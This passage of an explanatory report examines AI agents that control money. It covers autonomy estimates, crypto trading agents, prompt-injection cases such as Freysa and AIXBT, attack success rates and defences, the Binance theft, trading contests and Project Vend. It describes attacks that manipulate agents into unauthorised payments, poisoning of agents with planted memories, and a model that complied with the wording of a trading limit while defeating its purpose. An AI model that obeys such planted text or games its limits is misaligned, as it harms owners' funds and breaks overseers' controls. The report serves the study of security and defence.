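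The 73% estimate for calls with a person involved is probably too high. In a sample Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes identified a person where there was none. That suggests at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, had nobody involved at that point, though some may have had a human reviewer later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic couldn't see. The 73% also counts calls with a person involved "in some way", which is a looser standard than strictly having a human in the loop.

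People were less involved in difficult work. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and because experienced users bring the harder tasks.

The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, not jobs. If a trading agent looks up prices 99 times in each job and then makes one crypto transfer, its rate is 1%, even though every job ends in an irreversible action. Sampling by call also gives long coding jobs more weight because they involve many file edits. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls.

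Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, where a risk of 1 means that an error would have no consequences. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Running automated system health checks | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading crypto autonomously for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
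| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Autonomy and risk don't rise together across these groups. An agent that sends reminders unsupervised is less risky than one that handles medical records on request. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest, including apparent data thefts, were security tests.

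The crypto score is harder to trust, because Claude placed trading with money much closer to meeting reminders than to medical records. The trades may have been small or simulated, and Anthropic can't tell whether anyone executed them. An average can also hide the riskiest calls. For example, four calls with a risk of 1 and one with a risk of 7 average 2.2. Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions with each other and warns against reading much into any single number.

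Brokers' own figures don't fill this gap. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that Robinhood's figure of nearly 100,000 agent accounts in July counts those opened, not those in active use. The figure also doesn't show how many customers had let their agents trade without approval.

### The crypto agents that may not trade

In crypto, autonomy is also a selling point, and some projects may claim more of it than they have. According to a widely repeated headline in The Defiant, research from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group with members at several universities, found no evidence that most AI agent platforms trade autonomously. The paper is Yu, Zhao and Sui's *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), and their affiliations also include the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital and the blockchain company Ava Labs.

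Yu and colleagues started with 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects and a list of 182 venture-funded ones, and found 1,035 that offered trading or investment services. From these they picked ten to study, favouring large projects and a variety of strategies. They don't claim that the ten are representative. The Defiant's summary mentions more than 1,900 projects, but the researchers didn't check that many for autonomy.

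Three of the ten (Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena) actively trade with pooled funds. Axal and Giza place money in interest-earning schemes. The other five give advice or simulate trades. TrueNorth, for example, suggests trades and carries them out only if the user approves. Truth Terminal is also in this group, which is consistent with Andy Ayrey's statement that he controlled its wallet.

This count is better evidence that seven of the ten agents don't actively trade than that those seven aren't autonomous. Axal presents its service as autonomous, and a program that moves deposits between schemes without asking would be highly autonomous even though it isn't an active trader.

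Yu and colleagues had no direct test for autonomy, so they looked for public wallet addresses, which they found for four projects, including all three active traders. The addresses let them see an agent's transactions but not who approved them, because a transaction approved by a person and one made by an unattended program can leave the same kind of record. They couldn't verify independent trading even for these four projects, and they had less evidence for the others.

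According to the paper's abstract, which is more cautious than the headline, "many" of the sampled projects "do not yet provide clear evidence" of autonomous trading. In interviews, contributors to Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which more than 17,000 agents had launched by September 2025, likewise told Yu and colleagues that most agents were basic connections to other services and that few could carry out advanced trades. The team behind ElizaOS said language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. These were two teams' views of the market up to late 2025, before Coinbase and Robinhood opened their platforms to agents.

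*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, places most crypto trading agents in a middle category, able to execute transactions within set permissions. An agent designed to trade alone may still have a person signing its transactions. Yu and colleagues suggest that projects publish signed logs linking each decision to a trade, or run the agent in protected hardware that can prove which program made the decision.

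### What the $191.7 million measures

The same paper reports that 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 projects on Solana had a combined loss of $191.7 million at the end of February 2026. This figure does not measure what agents lost by trading. Only two of the projects, Eliza and Truth Terminal, are also among the ten in the autonomy survey.

Buying such a token is mostly a bet on its popularity, as buying LOBSTAR was a bet on the attention around Lobstar Wilde. The projects' own treasuries, which hold the money they manage, were up $34.3 million at the same date, mainly in unrealized gains. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) calls the study the most systematic audit of these projects so far, but notes that the audit measured the market in agents' tokens, not how well agents trade.

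The loss combines gains and losses from sales with changes in the value of tokens people still hold. Suppose someone buys 100 tokens at $1 each and sells 40 of them at $3, for a profit of $80. If the price then falls to 10 cents, the remaining 60 tokens, which cost $60, are worth $6, a paper loss of $54. The wallet's total gain is $26.

Yu and colleagues inferred purchases and sales from each wallet's daily balance, so their method treats a gift or a newly created token as a purchase at that day's price. If a wallet receives free tokens worth $1,000 and their value drops to $100, the method records a $900 loss, though the owner paid nothing.

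One small project, Aiccelerate DAO, accounts for about $166 million in losses, or 87% of the net figure. Its 9,982 wallets lost an average of $16,614. One wallet lost $56.7 million, while the median loss was about $30. Losses this concentrated could reflect a few large investors, or insiders who received tokens for free and whose losses the method overstates.

The net figure is the difference between much larger gains and losses. The most profitable 1% of winning wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. Total gains were therefore about $2.2 billion and total losses about $2.4 billion. About 62% of the wallets lost money. These figures help a good deal in judging the danger of buying agent-branded tokens, but very little in judging the danger of letting an agent trade.

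### What a wallet adds

A crypto wallet does not make an agent autonomous, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from IC3. Some companies argue that it does, because the agent can then earn and spend money to keep itself running. The survey lists this among common misconceptions and distinguishes an agent's ability to act on what it perceives and learns from its ability to resist tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither ability, since the model is no more capable than before and whoever runs the servers can still turn them off.

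Allen and colleagues argue that the wallet provides automation, because software can now make payments without a person approving each one. This doesn't require a blockchain. Robinhood's agents, for example, trade stocks through an ordinary brokerage account. Allen and colleagues think the advantage of blockchain payments is that the network can treat an agent's transaction like any other and is harder to censor.

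The disagreement is partly about what "autonomy" means. If it means acting without the user's involvement, removing the approval step increases it. Giving the agent a wallet only widens its permissions, and the owner can still require a signature for every transfer.

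## How outsiders manipulate agents that control money

A trading agent has to read news, posts, web pages and token descriptions written by strangers, who can plant text there to try to change what the agent does with its owner's money. This is prompt injection, the same technique used in the supplier's note in the invoice example.

### Why an agent can mistake text for an instruction

The model receives the owner's instructions and the output of the agent's tools as text in the same prompt. Developers mark which parts come from the owner and train models to give those parts priority. But this priority is only learned, and a cleverly written web page can sometimes override it. Ordinary payment software doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't treat the words in a "name" field as a command.

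In *Record Unauthorised Withdrawal: Was AI Used?*, the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) advises companies to restrict which data the model can reach and where it can send that data, rather than rely on telling it to ignore outside instructions.

Trading agents are harder to protect from manipulation than office assistants because they are supposed to act on what they read. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) review the security of agentic commerce, in which AI agents buy, sell and pay. They report that hostile text can reach a financial agent through news and market feeds, blockchain records such as token names and transaction notes, and messages from other agents. Filtering helps, but a strict filter might discard a real headline about a market crash.

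An attacker may be able to manipulate an agent with false information alone. A false report that an exchange has collapsed could lead an agent to sell, just as such reports fool human traders. A filter that searches for hidden commands would miss the report because it contains none.

If an agent saves hostile text in its notes, that text can also affect trades in later sessions. Mao and colleagues warn that the owner may not notice because the agent's behaviour changes gradually.

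### One hostile message in three arrangements

Suppose an agent manages $5,000 and reads a token description with hidden text written to make it send the money to a stranger, and suppose the text works one time in ten.

If an agent needs the user's approval, a manipulated model can only propose a transfer, and the user's review is the last check. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved many unsafe requests. A request to send the whole balance to an unknown address should be easier to spot than most of those, but an attacker could try something less conspicuous, such as getting the agent to recommend buying a token the attacker wants to sell.

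An agent with a capped exchange account can't transfer money to an attacker because it has no permission to withdraw. The attacker can still try to make the agent overpay for something the attacker owns. But the exchange decides which assets to list, so a newly created token probably won't be available, and the cap limits how much the agent can spend.

If the agent signs transfers without human approval, only a rule in the wallet's contract or at a signing service can block one, for instance by allowing payments only to addresses the owner has approved.

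| Arrangement (illustrative) | Check that can still stop the loss | Most the attacker can take | Average loss per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant whose user approves one bad request in three | The user's review | $5,000 | $167 |
| Account with a $1,000 daily cap and no withdrawals | The exchange's servers | $1,000 a day | $100 |
| Agent that signs alone, without limits | None | $5,000 | $500 |
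| Agent that signs alone, approved recipients only | The wallet or signing service | Nothing by direct transfer | $0 by direct transfer |

The capped figure assumes the agent spends the full $1,000 on something worthless before anyone notices. Even so, the cap prevents more loss in this example than the user's review does. A user who approved fewer than one in five bad requests would lose less on average than with the cap, but one careless approval could still cost $5,000. Using both the cap and the review reduces the average loss to $33.

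### The Freysa contest

Freysa was a game that invited players to manipulate an AI agent. In November 2024, its developers put the agent in charge of a prize fund on a blockchain and instructed it never to pay the money out. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message, and most of each fee went into the fund. The fee started at about $10 and rose with every message. After 481 failed attempts, one player sent a message that misled the model about what its payment tool was for, and the agent paid out the whole fund, about $47,000 in ether.

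Freysa's ban on payments existed only as text in the model's prompt. A smart contract that refused all payments would have protected the fund, but it would also have made the game impossible to win. The game therefore doesn't show that a sensibly built wallet would have failed, and the winner didn't steal anything.

The Freysa game shows that a long run of failed attacks is weak evidence that an agent is secure. If each message had a 1 in 482 chance of success, a developer who tested the agent with 100 messages would have had an 81% chance of seeing no failures. The real odds changed during the game because players could learn from earlier attempts. Attackers of a real trading agent can also keep trying, and planting text on a web page usually costs them much less than Freysa's players paid.

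### The AIXBT theft

AIXBT is an agent that comments on crypto markets on X. On 18 March 2025, it sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, to a stranger. The agent made the payment through a reply on X, so it looked as though somebody had talked the model into it.

The agent's developer, who posts as rxbt, said instead that an attacker had got into the dashboard that controls the agent and queued two fraudulent replies. By this account, the attacker didn't need to manipulate the model, because the agent was built to follow instructions from the dashboard.

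This is the best available explanation, but it relies on the developer's account, and the developer had a reason to prefer it. A token's price can depend on its agent's reputation, and a stolen login hurts that reputation less than a model that can be tricked. The explanation does fit the team's response, which, according to rxbt, was to move the agent to new servers, replace its keys and suspend access to the dashboard.

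Better protection for the dashboard might have prevented the loss of AIXBT's ether, and so might a transfer limit that nobody could raise from the same dashboard. A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

Some agent software has its own checks, but they may not catch theft. Another review titled *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature of the ElizaOS framework that gives each proposed transaction a risk score, based on the token's performance and market conditions, and blocks those that score badly. This could keep an agent from buying a collapsing memecoin, but it might let through a theft of ether, because ether is among the most widely traded crypto assets.

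### How often attacks succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test of attacks on agents, a 2025 competition in which people attacked agents built on 22 leading models across 44 scenarios. Of the 1.8 million attacks submitted, more than 60,000, or about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. At that rate, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed 82% of the time. In the competition, most agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

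Models and their safeguards have improved since then. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a version of Claude that works in a web browser and found that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards. The two tests used different attacks, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% is only a rough guide to progress. Anthropic said that 1% was still a meaningful risk.

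*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with more than 150 blockchain tasks and over 500 attacks. The models tested were much more vulnerable to false memories planted in an agent's stored history than to ordinary prompt injection. Defences designed for prompt injection gave limited protection against planted memories, and further training of the model worked considerably better. The result matters most for unattended agents, because they rely heavily on saved notes.

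A defence that performs well in its developers' own tests may fail against an attacker who studies it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences.

Changing the software around the model is more promising. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL that divides the work between two models. One plans the task from the user's request alone, and the other reads outside text but can't use tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before any action. The policy could, for example, bar payments to an address found on a web page. On AgentDojo,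 a set of test tasks that includes banking, CaMeL completed 77% with a guarantee that its security policies held, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

That drawback is minor for a payment agent, but the guarantee applies only to what the policies cover. If the owner's plan is to sell on bad news, false news can still trigger a sale.

Test results like these may not fully apply to trading. Mao and colleagues point out that AgentDojo and similar tests leave out attacks specific to finance. Newer financial tests have more realistic adversaries but don't fully cover dealings between agents.

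### Five groups of threats

Mao and colleagues sort the threats to financial agents into five groups. The last column shows how much a person's approval would probably help against each group, judging by their examples, though they don't rank the groups this way themselves.

| Group | What can go wrong | If no person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | Hostile text, false data, planted memories or a tampered model mislead the agent | The agent is as easy to mislead, but nobody can catch the result |
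| Transaction authorisation | A stolen key, a loose limit or a wrong unit lets an unwanted payment through | Worse, unless a wallet or server enforces limits |
| Trust between agents | Other agents use fake identities, collude or pass on hostile text | Worse, because agents act on messages nobody has read |
| Market manipulation | Attackers move prices against one agent or provoke many at once | Little change for a single trade; faster reactions when many agents trade |
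| Regulatory compliance | Payments evade reporting rules, or nobody can explain a trade | Harder to reconstruct why the agent acted |

Transaction authorisation depends most directly on the user. An agent can reason correctly and still produce the wrong transaction, for example by confusing units of currency. A user who wanted to send $50 and sees "send 50 ether" has a chance to stop it. Without the user, software has to compare the transaction with what the owner wanted. Mao and colleagues consider checking each proposed action against fixed rules the most robust single defence, though this takes time and attackers may try to get round it.

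Mao and colleagues cite an experiment in which hostile text spread from a single compromised agent by copying itself from one agent to the next. A person who had to approve each agent's actions could break this chain, so trust between agents is riskier when they run unattended. Human approval makes less difference to fake identities, because an attacker can create a hundred of them whether or not anybody approves the trades, and a user has little chance of telling them apart.

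A person's approval gives almost no protection against some forms of market manipulation. In a "sandwich attack", a trader sees someone else's purchase waiting for confirmation, buys first to push up the price, and sells right after that purchase goes through. A user who approved the purchase is just as exposed as an unattended agent, because the price moves after the approval. A rule that cancels the trade if the price gets too bad works in both cases. Sending the trade through a private channel also helps, though it adds a delay that Mao and colleagues put at 50 to 200 milliseconds, which hardly matters for rebalancing a portfolio.

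Limits on individual agents also cannot prevent herding, in which many agents built on similar models react to the same false signal. Even if each trade is within its owner's limits, the trades together can move the market.

The five groups describe possible attacks and don't show how often each has occurred. The review draws on 142 papers, standards and reports, but direct evidence for some kinds of attack comes from a single source. Mao and colleagues consider the most immediate dangers to be hostile text that triggers a payment, tools that supply false data or alter a transaction, and tampered plug-ins. Requiring the user's approval could catch some of these, but a user who sees the same false price as the agent may approve the same bad trade.

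### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in crypto from the exchange Binance. One of Binance's AI tools helped the attackers reach the people who maintained the exchange's wallets, though no trading agent was involved.

The attackers prepared for about five months. According to Binance (2026), an engineer on its wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool in June and downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September, they compromised a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems (Constantin, 2026). Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to get into the service that signs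 transactions for Binance's wallets.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that any private keys had leaked. The attackers didn't need them, because the signing service accepted requests made outside the normal withdrawal process. This was the last missing check before the money moved. If the service had signed only transfers that matched a genuine customer withdrawal, or had refused unusually large totals, it might have prevented most of the loss.

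The attackers first took 233 million XRP, a crypto asset, from five wallets in four minutes. Binance then suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had also used the signing service to give their own smart contract standing permission to move assets from one wallet. That permission was stored on the blockchain, so it kept working after Binance shut down its systems. The last unauthorised transfer went through almost four hours after the first.

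By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The exchange promised to cover the losses itself. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies responsibility.

### How much AI mattered to the theft

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI is "making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees about this case. He argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The rest of the attack relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and he said none of it required an AI model.

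The published facts fit Segal's account better. Zhao's remark is about hacking in general, and the known steps don't show that the thieves used AI of their own, though they may have, for example to write convincing messages. Lee thought they had probably used AI hacking tools because the exchange was so well defended, but he acknowledged that nobody had confirmed this, and he wrote before Binance published its findings. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such thefts worse soon, which could be true even if AI contributed little to this one.

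Some coverage also overstates the part AI coding played. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, refers to the June download, in which the AI coding tool was only the bait. The malicious software was in a tampered installer for a common programming tool, and the engineer could have found it while searching for some other program.

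The internal AI tool probably mattered more, since it helped the attackers get from an ordinary engineer's computer to those of the wallet developers, though they might have found another way. An AI tool that can act on colleagues' computers is valuable to anyone who takes over a single employee's account. The intruders already had an insider's access when they turned to the tool, so the case resembles AIXBT's more than Freysa's, and training the model to distrust web pages would not have helped. Narrower permissions for the tool might have helped, as might requiring a second employee's approval before it changed anything on another person's computer.

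Binance has since hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its procedures (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*). Until outside investigators publish their findings, the account of what the AI tool did comes mainly from the company that owned it.

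## What unattended agents earn and what they do to markets

An unattended agent can lose money by trading badly, even if no one attacks it. To test how well language models trade, several groups have given them accounts and let them place orders without approval.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 ran for 17 days from 18 October 2025. Six models each received $10,000 in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* sets out the rules. The models could bet on the rise or fall of six crypto assets through perpetual futures, futures contracts with no end date. Every two to three minutes, each model received recent prices, some standard indicators and the state of its account, but no news. All six had the same prompt, and each had to name in advance the prices at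 which it would take a profit or cut a loss. Positions could be up to 20 times the deposit behind them, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

Only two models made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives closing balances from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. His figures for the four models that lost money differ from Sina's.

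| Model | Return (Sina) | Return (ForkLog's balances) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* supports Sina's figure for GPT-5. By either count, the six accounts together lost 28% to 30% of their combined $60,000. Bitcoin traded at around $107,000 at both the start and end of the season, so someone who held it throughout would have roughly broken even and beaten four of the six models.

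### Borrowing and luck

One of Claude's trades, which Nof1 published in full, shows how much borrowing magnified the results. On 19 October, Claude's account was worth $10,259. Claude bought futures on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000, or 6.5 times the account. The next day the price reached Claude's target of $111,000, a rise of 2.8% that earned about $1,840, or 18% of the account. If the price had fallen by 1.5% to the level at which Claude planned to sell, the loss would have been about $1,030, or 10% of the account.

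In Nof1's tests, Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. Its 22% gain may have come more from the size of its bets than from better forecasts. In early test runs, the models traded so often that fees wiped out their gains, so Nof1 let them borrow and rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades.

Luck could have produced a similar ranking. Suppose six traders each toss a coin to decide whether to bet on a rise or a fall, and each borrows enough to hold five times the value of their account. If the price then moves by 4.5%, every winner gains 22.5% before fees, about as much as Qwen did. At least one trader will win in 98% of such contests, and at least two will win in 89%. A single run can't separate skill from luck, though a second would help. Nof1 acknowledges this, and reports that the rankings changed from one run to the next.

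The models' behaviour was more consistent than their returns. Claude almost never bet that a price would fall, and Gemini made the most trades, 238 compared with Qwen's 43. Small changes in the prompt also had large effects. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order despite a note explaining the order, so they mistook a rising market for a falling one or the reverse.

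In another test, Nof1 barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model issued a new trading plan in place of the fourth hold, then went back to holding. This followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose, and a model could get around a spending limit written as an instruction in the same way.

### Later contests, different winners

Nof1 ran a follow-up, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025, in which eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology stocks. Each model had four accounts of $10,000, for a total of $320,000 across the eight models. One account was a baseline, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the model its rivals' results, and one allowed maximum borrowing.

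Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the 32 together lost about a third of their money, according to Sina. The best model was a new version of Grok, whose predecessor had lost around half its money in the first season. It gained 34.6% in the account where it could see its rivals' results, and 12.1% across all four of its accounts. Qwen, which had won the first season with only 43 trades, made 1,418 in one account this time. The second full season had not begun by late November 2026.

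*Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), reports on ten models that each started with $100,000 and traded mainly currencies for six weeks from April. The university describes live market conditions but doesn't specify whether the money was real. Qwen gained 9.9%, while DeepSeek, the runner-up in Alpha Arena's first season, came last with a loss of 15.1%. A customer who chose DeepSeek for its Alpha Arena result would therefore have done badly in the HKU contest, though the two results don't contradict each other because the model versions and markets were different.

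*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined how quickly such rankings change. Five models traded stocks and crypto with pretend money for 30 days under several set-ups. Within each of four set-ups, pairs of models swapped places on total return between 19 and 29 times. Scores for particular skills, such as using tools well or following rules, were much more stable, but the most skilful model often wasn't the most profitable. In the set-up that tested tool use, Grok had the highest return and the lowest tool-use score.

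### Repeated runs on data the models hadn't seen

Researchers can easily repeat a trial by replaying past prices, which traders call a backtest. But a language model may have learned from its training data which stocks rose in that period. Wang (2026) tested this in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For dates after its training, the correlation fell to 0.25, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

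News can also leak future information into a backtest. If a headline from 4.05 p.m. is filed only under that day's date, an agent can appear to trade on it at the 4 p.m. close. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade with headlines filed by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline appeared at its true time and the trade took place at the next opening.

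With these leaks closed, Wang ran six small and mid-size models a total of 91 times. They traded 56 large US stocks, without borrowing, through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Three of the models had finished training before the 2026 period began.

Wang then separated each agent's skill from its exposure to the market. If stocks rise by 12% and an agent keeps half its money in them, it will earn about 6% without choosing well. Analysts call the part of a return that such exposure can't explain "alpha". In its simplest form, ignoring interest on cash,

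alpha = agent's return − (beta × market's return)

where beta measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with the market. Wang's version also allows for styles of investing, such as a preference for fast-growing companies.

None of the 91 runs had an alpha clearly different from zero, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. In 2026 the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while an S&P 500 index fund returned 12.1%. The models lost less than the market in 2022, mainly because they held so much cash. In 2020 they cut their stock holdings from 69% of their money at the market's peak to 14% at the bottom, and missed much of the recovery. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent in both 2020 and 2026.

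Wang also measured how much luck affects a single run. Two runs of the same model over the same period, with only the random starting point changed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Even with about a year of daily returns, the typical uncertainty in an agent's alpha was 7.2 points a year, so only an edge of about 14% a year would have been distinguishable from luck. This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the trial's length. After 17 trading days it would be about 28 points, and an agent would need an edge of roughly 55% a year. Alpha Arena's heavy borrowing would increase the uncertainty further.

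The agents were better at following instructions than at picking stocks. When a line in the prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, the share it held in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average. Removing the headlines made no measurable difference to returns. An investor with a sound plan might therefore find an agent useful for carrying it out. Wang's results don't show whether the strongest models pick stocks better. They also come from replayed markets, in which the agents' own orders had little effect.

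### Thousands of agents with their users' money

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test with real money in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their company, DX Research Group, ran a 21-day contest in February and March 2026 in which 3,505 user-funded accounts traded 12 memecoins. Each account had its own agent, which decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. Users adjusted sliders for settings such as risk and trade size, and could add written instructions.

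Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account kept just 49% of its value, yet users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. These figures are consistent if the larger accounts did much better than the smaller ones, but Barton and colleagues don't explain the difference. The contest also made it hard to profit. Buying a token and selling it again cost about 4.5% in fees, and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token, both of which users would have avoided by holding ether.

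From June to August, the company ran a second group of agents on Hyperliquid, mostly with pretend money but at live prices. In one week, 15% of the active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders, so the real gap could be smaller. The agents' clearest mistake was to borrow about as much in volatile markets as in calm ones, with a median position of five times the deposit behind it in both.

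Telling the agents to be careful did not help. Some prompts required them to calculate how far the price could fall before the exchange would close the position, but agents that did so bet just as much as before, and the exchange closed their positions more often, 5.8% of the time compared with 1.2%. By contrast, Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically selling after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, though not enough to make the agents profitable.

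A stronger model might not have done better either. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although one model cost about 25 times as much as another. Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent, but its consistency did not earn it more. When it faced the same situation three times, it changed its choice in 35% of cases, compared with 90% or more for two Qwen models. Results also varied with timing. In one test, two identical agents ran 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

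### A shop run by Claude

Running a shop is slower than trading and involves dealing with people who want something from the shopkeeper. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while Andon Labs employees filled the shelves. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit, which included the warning "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0".

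The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to just under $800. According to Anthropic, the largest drop came when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. It also passed up a profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. After one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

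Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, but Anthropic changed many things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers these procedures among the most effective changes. The agent could set prices and promise refunds alone, but a person still checked every purchase because the agent had no means of paying suppliers.

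Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and, in Anthropic's view, shared many of its blind spots. Both agents welcomed a proposal to agree now on a price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who later took over testing, also found ways to get goods for free.

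### Similar agents making the same trade

An agent that loses its owner's money affects few other people, but thousands of agents can together harm a market even if each one works as designed. By contrast, the 2012 incident at Knight Capital was a malfunction in which a single firm's software sent orders by mistake.

One danger is that similar agents will herd, which Barton and colleagues saw happen with real money. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in their contest bought the same memecoin, FEET, within an hour, and purchases peaked at 441 in a minute. Late buyers in such a rush pay a price that earlier buyers have already pushed up.

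The agents' portfolios also became more alike. The average overlap between two agents' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47 during the contest, on a scale where 0 means that they hold no tokens in common and 1 means that they hold exactly the same ones. Part of this increase may have occurred because tokens were eliminated, which left the agents fewer to choose from.

All of these agents used the same Qwen model, but that may not be the only cause of their herding. Agents in the second group saw a short list of assets with large recent price moves or heavy trading, and they chose assets on that list about five times as often as they would have by picking at random. They bought the third-ranked riser, which was on the list, 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not, though the two had behaved almost identically in the market. A platform that shows every customer's agent the same list could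 therefore cause herding even among agents built on different models, and it could reduce herding by varying the list.

The FEET episode took place in a small market made for agents, with about $20 million in total trading. It doesn't show that agents can move the price of bitcoin or a large company's shares, where they account for a small part of the trading. People also rush into the same memecoin, and Barton and colleagues had no comparable group of human traders to show whether the agents did this more.

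### Sales that trigger further sales

Agents can sell together even when their predictions differ. Many traders set a "stop-loss", a price at which the software sells automatically to prevent a larger loss. Each sale lowers the price a little, which can set off the next trader's stop-loss.

The token pool described in the case of Lobstar Wilde can illustrate this. Suppose a pool holds 1 million tokens and $1 million, so that a token costs $1. Three groups of agents each own 50,000 tokens and will sell if the price drops below $0.95, $0.90 and $0.80 respectively. Somebody unconnected with them then sells 30,000 tokens. After a total of s tokens have entered the pool, the price is

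1 ÷ (1 + s/1,000,000)²

| Event | Tokens sold so far | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sells | 30,000 | $0.94 |
| The first group sells | 80,000 | $0.86 |
| The second group sells | 130,000 | $0.78 |
| The third group sells | 180,000 | $0.72 |

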